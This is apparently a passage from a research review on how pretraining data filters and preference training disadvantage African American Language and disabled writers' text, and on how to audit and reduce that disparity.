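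Later studies support the finding of covert prejudice more clearly than the finding that it differs from open prejudice. Kondapally and colleagues found that newer models also rated AAL tweets less favorably, but naming the dialect sometimes widened the gap instead of hiding it. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same kind of test and found unfavorable associations in every model it tested, even when the prompt named African Americans.

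The evidence on non-native speakers is less direct. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who put a short biography of the user before each factual question. When the biography described someone with limited English or little education, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often, and their answers were less accurate and more patronizing. The questions stayed the same, so the models were responding to the biography, not to the user's writing. Haq and Saldías found that stating an identity and writing in a dialect can affect refusals differently, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

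Reward models' errors on safety questions in AAL could make such misjudgments worse by rewarding them.

### Whether filtering is the cause

These weaknesses might have arisen without any filter. AAL is rare even in lightly filtered corpora. How the tokenizer splits text could also put AAL at a disadvantage, as could later training. Yang tested the tokenizer's effect by having nine models read the problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so tokenization is probably not the main cause.

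Two other results suggest that a shortage of AAL in the corpus is only part of the problem. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models predicted AAL better than smaller versions trained on the same data. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* got six models to favor AAL continuations more often by adjusting their internal states, without further training, so the models had evidently learned more AAL than they normally used.

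Hofmann and colleagues blame models' covert prejudice against speakers of African American Language (AAL) on text in the corpus, not on missing text. The web contains parodies of AAL written to mock its speakers. Filters and human feedback remove much of the openly racist material because people recognize it, but nobody screens for covert prejudice. If this explanation is right, restoring AAL pages would reduce the prejudice only if those pages were mostly real AAL. Some of the AAL that survives filtering is stereotyped.

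Training experiments can isolate the effect of a filter. The experiment that comes closest to measuring this effect by dialect is old and did not filter a pretraining corpus. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) started with OpenAI's already trained GPT-2 and applied four methods to make its output less toxic. One method, further training on harmless comments, resembles a toxicity filter. The others steer the model or screen its output as it generates text.

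The detoxification methods worked, but they harmed performance more on AAL. Perplexity rose more on harmless AAL tweets than on their mainstream rewrites. It was about three times as high on the AAL tweets before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with one method at its strongest setting. Crowd workers also judged that the detoxified models stayed on topic less often after an AAL prompt. Xu and colleagues trace this to training data in which annotators had too often labelled AAL as toxic. The experiment is good evidence that removing toxicity can damage a model's handling of a dialect, but it is weaker evidence about quality filters, which don't learn from toxicity labels.

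In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining filters and trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of C4 and the Pile. Removing the 9 percent of C4 that a quality classifier scored lowest raised average question-answering performance by 2.5 percent. Removing 54 percent still raised the average slightly but lowered performance on questions about books by 6.7 percent. A toxicity filter that removed 39 percent of C4 lowered the average by 2.7 percent. It also made the models less likely to write toxic text and worse at recognizing it. The paper reports the question-answering results by subject, not by the dialect of the question.

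More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether filtering helps at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* trained models on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text when trained for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra pages with shuffled words. The test texts came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a synthetic corpus, so the raw text helped the models predict mainstream, educational prose.

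If keeping all the text improves a model by its developers' own measures, they could keep AAL without sacrificing quality. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* estimates that, for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would produce a better model than filtered text only after about 10^30 computing operations. By the paper's rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 10^26, or one ten-thousandth as many. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) also found that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus than from one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. The two results are compatible because the models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* were also trained on the raw text for many passes.

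These pretraining studies mainly report prediction loss, benchmark scores and toxicity, which cannot show whether a filter widened the gap between AAL and mainstream English. The closest result that compares social groups comes from models trained on images and text. According to *FineVision* (2025), Pouget and colleagues (2024) found that keeping only English captions raised scores on benchmarks centered on Western countries but made the model worse for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. An average score can therefore improve while the model gets worse for some groups. But that filter selected captions by language rather than style, and the groups were not groups of writers.

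It is plausible that filtering contributes to models' weaknesses on AAL, but no experiment described here shows how much. For autistic, dyslexic and Deaf writers, even the tests of finished models described above give only weak evidence.

### From missing voices to missing values

Alignment means getting a model to act in accordance with what people intend and value. One argument for keeping nonstandard writing is that a model trained without it will be less well aligned with the people who write it. The argument needs four premises:

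1. Filters remove a larger share of one group's writing than of other people's.
2. The removed writing expresses values that are rarer or distorted in the text that remains.
3. The values expressed in pretraining text affect how the finished model behaves.
4. Later training does not supply the missing values.

There is strong evidence that the C4 blocklist removes a disproportionate share of writing in AAL, weaker evidence that quality classifiers do the same, and only indirect evidence that filters remove more of disabled people's writing. Much of what autistic people write probably has no feature that a filter would penalize, so filters may not remove a disproportionate share of it.

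The most doubtful premise is that removing a writing style also removes the values of the people who use it. Suppose a man opposes the closure of a local school. He complains in AAL on a forum, then writes to the newspaper in mainstream English. A filter that drops the forum post may keep the letter, which expresses the same view. An editor can also correct a Deaf columnist's grammar without changing her opinion.

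Edited prose gives a selective picture because people with more time and schooling write more of it, often for outsiders. A letter opposing a school closure might discuss the city's budget, while a forum post explains that the new bus route means the writer's niece has to get up at five. A model trained only on such letters would learn that people oppose school closures but might miss what bothers them most. Comparing removed and retained pages by members of the same group would show how often this happens.

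Some evidence supports the premise that pretraining has lasting effects. GPT-3.5's covert prejudice was about as strong as GPT-3's, even though GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback. Yang also cites *Reward models inherit value biases from pretraining*, a 2026 paper by Christian and colleagues. But the persistence of a prejudice about a group doesn't show that a model lacks the group's own values.

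If developers recruit enough speakers of African American Language (AAL) as annotators, the speakers' values can also influence the model through preference data, even if the corpus contains none of their writing. An AAL speaker can choose between two answers in mainstream English, and the reward model learns from the choice.

Asking people can also reveal preferences that their writing does not. The AAL-speaking students who rated chatbots for Finch and colleagues preferred text replies in mainstream English, and a developer could hardly have guessed that from a collection of AAL posts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites studies in which Black users found it hurtful when a model corrected their dialect and wanted to choose when the model used AAL.

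However, annotators can choose only from the answers they are shown. If the model misreads the tenant's message to mean that the landlord told her about the heat, every answer may miss her problem, and choosing the best one won't fix that. A model has to interpret people's words correctly before it can learn much from their preferences. The argument is therefore most convincing as the modest claim that removing AAL is more likely to make a model worse at recognizing what a speaker wants in a particular conversation than to erase AAL speakers' values from it.

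### Reasons to leave the writing out

Filtering saves a lot of computing. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) notes that 38 billion tokens chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier produced a model about as good as one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. AAL speakers also use chatbots for math and medical questions, so they benefit from a more capable model. A gain of several points on every question could outweigh a somewhat wider dialect gap, but developers would have to measure both to know.

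Toxicity filters also keep a model from learning some abuse, but Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that they make it worse at recognizing abuse. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) instead added posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to the pretraining data. The model became more toxic at first, but after the team steered it away from toxicity, it was less toxic than models that had seen less of this material.

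Many removals may also be unnecessary. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students review 500 web sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 percent of those a pretraining filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for ordinary web text could differ.

Privacy is another reason to leave text out, but quality filters protect it unevenly. Longpre and colleagues found that the C4 pages their classifier scored highly had fewer email addresses, street addresses and phone numbers, but more names. Someone who describes a diagnosis on a support forum may be easy to identify even if the post contains none of these details.

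Some writers do not want developers to use their work. A member of an autism forum may have written for a few hundred people who share her experience, and she hasn't necessarily agreed to help train a commercial product just because a crawler can reach the page. She may also want chatbots to understand autistic people better. Developers can satisfy both wishes if they can get similar writing from people who agree to provide it.

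A style filter is no substitute for asking writers whether their work may be used for training. It may exclude a dyslexic blogger who would have been glad to contribute, and keep a perfectly spelled post by a forum member who would have objected.

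## How to measure the disparity and how to reduce it

A convincing audit would need writing by people who have said which group they belong to and agreed to take part. Existing studies only partly meet this standard. *Data Caricatures* tested 16 filters but relied on a dialect classifier for its labels. Lucy and colleagues used website owners' own descriptions, but left out race and gender because few "about" pages state them and guessing would cause errors.

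### Collecting the text

The auditor would recruit AAL speakers and, as separate groups, dyslexic, autistic and Deaf writers. They would contribute pages they had already published, such as reviews, instructions and forum posts. The auditor would match each page with a comparison writer's page of similar length on the same narrow topic. "Food" is too broad a topic, since a recipe for fried catfish and a restaurant review could score very differently in any dialect.

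Matched pairs of texts would then isolate the effect of style. An AAL speaker can write the same page in AAL and in standard English, and a dyslexic writer's draft can be paired with its corrected version. Autistic writing has no known feature of spelling or grammar that could be changed to create such a pair, so an audit of it would have to rely mainly on natural text.

Asking for consent keeps samples small. Suppose each group contributes 500 documents, and a filter keeps 50 from the comparison group and 35 from the other group. The retention ratio is 0.70, but its 95 percent interval runs from 0.46 to 1.06. That range includes 1, so there may be no disparity. Matched pairs need fewer texts. Suppose 500 pages each exist in mainstream English and in dialect, and the filter keeps 50 of the mainstream versions and the dialect versions of 35 of those same 50 pages. Then 15 pages pass only in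 mainstream English and none pass only in dialect. If either version were equally likely to be the one that passes, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 16,000 audits. Both calculations treat documents as independent, so an auditor with several pages per writer should calculate the uncertainty across writers instead.

### Rules, rewriting and natural text

Software is the easiest way to make matched pairs. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote conversion rules for 11 features of AAL and asked fluent speakers whether the results were acceptable. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) covers more dialects, using rules drawn from linguistics research and checked by native speakers. Its conversions predicted how models would perform on a benchmark that people had translated.

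But the rules don't work on every text. *EnDive* (2025) found that Multi-VALUE's success rate varied by dataset and dialect, and used GPT-4o to translate instead, with three example sentences for each dialect. Its translations may read more naturally, but language models often write predictable prose, which could hide a penalty that a perplexity filter imposes.

People can also rewrite texts from one dialect into the other. A rewriter may tidy a text or change its meaning, and a filter could react to that, so it matters which version is the rewrite. It is the mainstream version in the tweet pairs that several studies used, where the AAL is authentic, and the AAL version in Yang's reasoning problems. On Yang's similarity scale, the tweets and their rewrites scored 0.92, while mainstream tweets and copies with some letters swapped scored 0.956. Real dialect may differ more from mainstream English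 than a few typing errors do, or the rewriters may have changed more than the dialect.

| Test material | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based conversion | Finding which feature lowers a score | May use features more often than real writers do |
| Rewriting by speakers | Measuring the effect of style | Costly, and the rewriter may change the meaning |
| Natural text | Measuring how many real pages a filter drops | Subject and layout can differ between groups |

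An audit should measure the disparity on natural text and use speakers' rewrites to test whether style causes it. The auditor can then apply rule-based conversion one rule at a time to find which features matter.

### Running the filters

The auditor should save every score, not just whether a page passed, and then calculate the retention ratio at many cutoffs, since the same gap in scores removes more pages at a strict cutoff. If a filter combines several scores, the auditor should save each one separately. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a filter that drops a page if it falls below the minimum on any of four scores: writing, coherence, completeness and safety. This step kept 23.2 of 34.2 billion documents, or 68 percent. A dyslexic writer's page might pass on three scores and fail only on writing, and the overall retention rate doesn't show which score caused a page to be dropped.

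Each filter should run alone on the original pages, and then the whole pipeline should run in order. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, an English filter kept 28.2 percent of tokens from raw Common Crawl text, a repetition filter kept 45.3 percent, and a rule requiring common words such as *the* kept 50.4 percent. If the three were independent, together they would keep 6.4 percent. A pipeline with all three and several similar filters kept 13 percent, because the filters remove much of the same text. That overlap could be larger for one group's pages than another's, so tests of single filters can't establish the overall disparity.

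Later training needs a different test, because a model's replies don't always show what it was trained to prefer. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English, and measured how much each stage of training raised the probability of each. After preference training, ten open models answered nearly everyone in standard English. But in all ten, the training had favored matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAL or Singlish (colloquial Singapore English).

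That result comes from a test the team designed after registering its plans. The planned analysis showed a clear effect in only two models. The test also mostly compares spelling with grammar, so social prestige may not be the cause.

### What each measure hides

The same counts can look mild or severe depending on the measure. The table compares two invented filters, each run on 10,000 documents from a comparison group and 10,000 from a second group.

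| Measure | Strict filter: keeps 1,000 and 700 | Lenient filter: keeps 9,000 and 8,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention ratio | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Ratio of removal rates | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio for being kept | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Extra documents the second group loses | 300 | 500 |

The strict filter looks worse by the retention ratio, the lenient filter looks worse by the ratio of removal rates, and the two look alike by the odds ratio. For training data, the retention ratio is the most useful because it determines the mix of text the model learns from. The second group supplies half of the original documents, but only 41 percent of those the strict filter keeps and 49 percent of those the lenient filter keeps. A retention ratio of 0.70 could describe a loss of 300 documents or 300 million, however, so auditors should also publish the counts.

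An odds ratio is especially easy to misread when the outcome is rare. Chambers and Kelley's odds ratio of 1.25, for example, compares two groups in which an AI-text detector flagged almost no posts.

An average score gap does not account for the cutoff or the spread of scores. A regression coefficient has the same problem and also depends on what the researcher adjusts for. In one of Kou and colleagues' models, the preference for British and Australian spelling was −0.031 before adjustment for the length and initial probability of the replies, and +0.012 after it. Kou and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

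Any rate also depends on which documents the auditor started with. Stranisci and colleagues report that, among sentences flagged by at least one of four filters, the C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Both rates would be far lower on ordinary web text.

### A worked example with wrong labels

Suppose the strict filter's second group consists of documents that a dialect classifier labelled AAL. The retention ratio is 0.70, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.64 to 0.77. This interval accounts only for chance variation, not for errors in the classifier's labels.

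Now suppose only 45 percent of the labels are correct, about the share that AAL speakers confirmed in the classifier's most accurate score band. Of the 10,000 documents labelled AAL, 4,500 would then be in AAL and 5,500 would not. The filter kept 700 of the 10,000, and the true ratio depends on how many of those 700 were mislabelled.

| Share of mislabelled documents kept | Mislabelled documents kept | AAL documents kept | True retention ratio |
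|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 150 | 0.33 |
| 7% | 385 | 315 | 0.70 |
| About 4.5% | 250 | 450 | 1.00 |
| 3% | 165 | 535 | 1.19 |

If the mislabelled documents are ordinary mainstream pages, the filter should keep them at the comparison group's rate of 10 percent, and the true disparity is much worse than the measured one. If they are junk, such as lists of search terms, the filter might keep only 3 percent of them. In that case, it keeps real AAL documents at a higher rate than the comparison group, and the apparent disparity comes entirely from the junk. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 0.70 but would not correct the error caused by mislabelling.

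The remedy is to have AAL speakers read a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. They would find AAL in about 21 percent of them if the true ratio is 0.33, and in about 76 percent if it is 1.19. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart. The speakers should also read samples of the removed documents and of the comparison group, because a classifier can miss AAL as well as wrongly detect it.

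### Labels for disability

Asking writers to identify themselves avoids a classifier's errors, but it misses people who don't disclose that they are autistic or don't know it. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80 percent of autistic women were undiagnosed at 18. They suggest that a better-controlled study would check the results of every participant's autism evaluation. This would make the labels more certain, but exclude many undiagnosed people and require others to hand over medical information. For an audit of filters, self-identification seems the better choice, with a separate analysis of writers who have a diagnosis.

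Such an audit can still be useful if a moderate number of labels are wrong. Suppose 20 percent of the autistic group is not autistic and 3 percent of the comparison group is. If these errors are unrelated to how people write, the measured difference in retention rates will be 77 percent of the true one and in the same direction. The direction could reverse in the AAL example because the mislabelled documents were unlike both groups' writing.

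Privacy is a harder problem, because a classifier for autism would identify autistic people, whereas a dialect classifier estimates a feature of the text. Jaiswal and Washington (2024) built an autism classifier from tweets in *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, hoping to make screening more affordable. In an *Addendum*, they acknowledged that they had not obtained explicit consent and said they had deleted all their data and models. They warned that insurers could use such models to profile people, colleges to assess applicants, and governments to monitor citizens.

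Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data*, argue that researchers need explicit consent to collect labels about neurodiversity, and should design their studies with the communities concerned. Chambers and Kelley kept their collection of Reddit posts private to prevent misuse.

An audit of quality filters doesn't need a classifier for autism. Many of these filters are small enough to run on a laptop, so participants could score their own pages and send the auditor only the scores, topics and lengths. The auditor would publish totals for each group, but other researchers couldn't check the texts for errors.

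### Changing the filter

If a classifier gives AAL low scores because its reference corpus contains hardly any, developers could add some. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what an ideal classifier would do with it:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of page x in the reference corpus and p_web(x) is its probability on the web. A page therefore scores well if it is more typical of the reference corpus than of the web. Suppose AAL makes up 0.1 percent of web pages and a developer raises it to 1 percent of the reference corpus. If the AAL pages in both are alike, each is ten times as probable in the reference corpus as on the web and scores 0.91. At most a tenth of web pages can score that high, so a filter that keeps the top-scoring tenth would keep these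 pages.

Adding AAL examples to the reference corpus may have little effect on real classifiers. Classifiers that use embeddings may barely distinguish an AAL forum post from any other forum post, and text that resembles ordinary web pages scores low even if it comes from the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one reference corpus into ten parts by score. Models trained with stricter filtering were better at predicting the top part and much worse at predicting the bottom part, where AAL examples could end up.

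A badly chosen reference corpus can also make the model worse. Very strict filtering lowered accuracy on science questions when the reference corpus was mathematical web pages. None of these experiments added dialect, so the benefit to AAL is untested.

Developers could instead set a separate cutoff for each source or register. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) found that existing filters favor structured, knowledge-rich text and often give authentic social media comments low scores. If filters compared comments only with other comments, an AAL comment would no longer be at a disadvantage for being a comment, though its dialect might still lower its score.

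Reducing the disparity would probably lower benchmark scores, as happened in the experiments with online discussion in *Register Always Matters*. Some of that drop may come from the choice of tests, which put some registers at a disadvantage, according to the paper. None of the tests measures skill with poetry, for example.

Using several scores instead of one can also recover useful pages. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, labelled web pages by properties such as reasoning depth and whether the information will stay true, then used the labels to select pages from the quality tier just below the top. Training on the selected pages improved results by an average of 12.1 percent on reasoning and 9.5 percent on coding, compared with training on all pages in that tier. It also produced better results on both than training on the unfiltered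 top tier.

The method favors practical knowledge that doesn't go out of date, so it might help a dyslexic mechanic whose repair guide is useful but unpolished. But the effect depends on the properties chosen. Keeping only pages with no ties to a particular culture or place improved reasoning and coding but slightly lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. That filter would drop much writing about local customs, including some by AAL speakers. The study did not measure which writers benefited.

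Dropping word lists is the best-supported way to keep more AAL, because the C4 blocklist removed so much of it, but doing so also lets in more sexual, abusive and stereotyped text. Switching to a different list would not be neutral either. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, the HateBase list flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people, while the C4 list did the reverse. A compromise would be to use the list only to select pages for a closer check.

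### Changing the sources and the judges

*Data Caricatures* advises choosing sources that include AAL speakers, especially for models used in medicine or law, where these speakers already face unequal treatment. It also suggests changing the benchmarks, since developers have little reason to keep AAL if no test requires it.

Getting text with permission takes work and produces much less of it. *DiaLLM* (2026) assembled about 20 million tokens from 18 national and regional varieties of English for further pretraining, contacting the teams that held the collections where necessary. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, that would be about one token in 750,000. A collection this small may therefore be more useful for further training or for testing filters than as part of a general corpus.

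More varied annotators could reduce errors in toxicity filters and reward models, but they won't always agree. The two linguistics students in Stranisci and colleagues' audit agreed on whether to remove a sentence 85 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.46. They marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads treated women as commodities, but kept others because removal would make sex workers less visible. Developers also have to decide whose judgment counts when annotators disagree, because a majority vote could overrule the only AAL speaker on a panel.

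Kou and colleagues tested whether preference data can teach a model to reply in the user's dialect. By their count, fewer than 1 percent of prompts in two public preference collections contained dialect. They added pairs in which a reply in African American Language or Singlish was preferred to the same reply in standard English. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14 percent of the data, had no measurable effect. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, the model matched users' dialects slightly more, but it also began inserting dialect into replies to people who wrote standard English.

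The team then added pairs that penalized exaggerated dialect and dialect the user hadn't used. Matching rose by 0.173, compared with 0.043 for the simpler pairs, on a scale where 1 means replies differ as much as the users' requests do. Replies to users of standard English showed no measurable increase in dialect, and the model followed instructions as well as before.

Even so, the method met only two of its five preregistered criteria. The model still used some dialect when asked for standard English, and its AAL replies used the trained features at only 17 percent of the user's rate. On a larger model, the gain was just 0.017. The requests were also converted into AAL by software rather than written by AAL speakers.

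The experiment shows that preference data can change how a model treats dialect, though this may take a great deal of data. Whether AAL speakers want these replies is a separate question, which the experiment does not answer. Students who used AAL preferred mainstream English from a text chatbot, and Kou and colleagues leave the choice to speakers. For many users, a better aim may be a reward model that scores AAL answers fairly when someone requests them.

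### Publishing retention rates

Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers release word lists together with figures on how often the lists flag each group. Developers could do the same for quality filters. Removal rates by source are easy to publish because they require no information about authors, and they can reveal unexpected differences that an overall rate hides. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that scores Somali text by its overlap with longer Wikipedia articles and drops the lowest 15 percent. The filter dropped 20.6 percent of documents from Wikipedia itself but only 5.8 percent from CC100, a collection of web text.

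A low retention rate can have causes other than bias against a dialect. *DiaLLM* kept 100 percent of its British text, 41.5 percent of its Indian text and 38.0 percent of its Canadian text. Canadian English is much closer to the American standard than Indian English is, yet a smaller share of it was kept. The paper attributes the differences to formatting, transcript quality and missing material.

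To measure rates for AAL, developers would need AAL speakers to check a sample of labels. For autistic, dyslexic or Deaf writers, they would need volunteers, and they should not try to guess which writers on the web have disabilities. A shared test set, written by paid participants and held by an organization they trust, would let many developers report these rates without each collecting sensitive data. The test set would need to be replaced regularly, because developers could tune a filter to accept its texts without treating other pages by the same groups any better.
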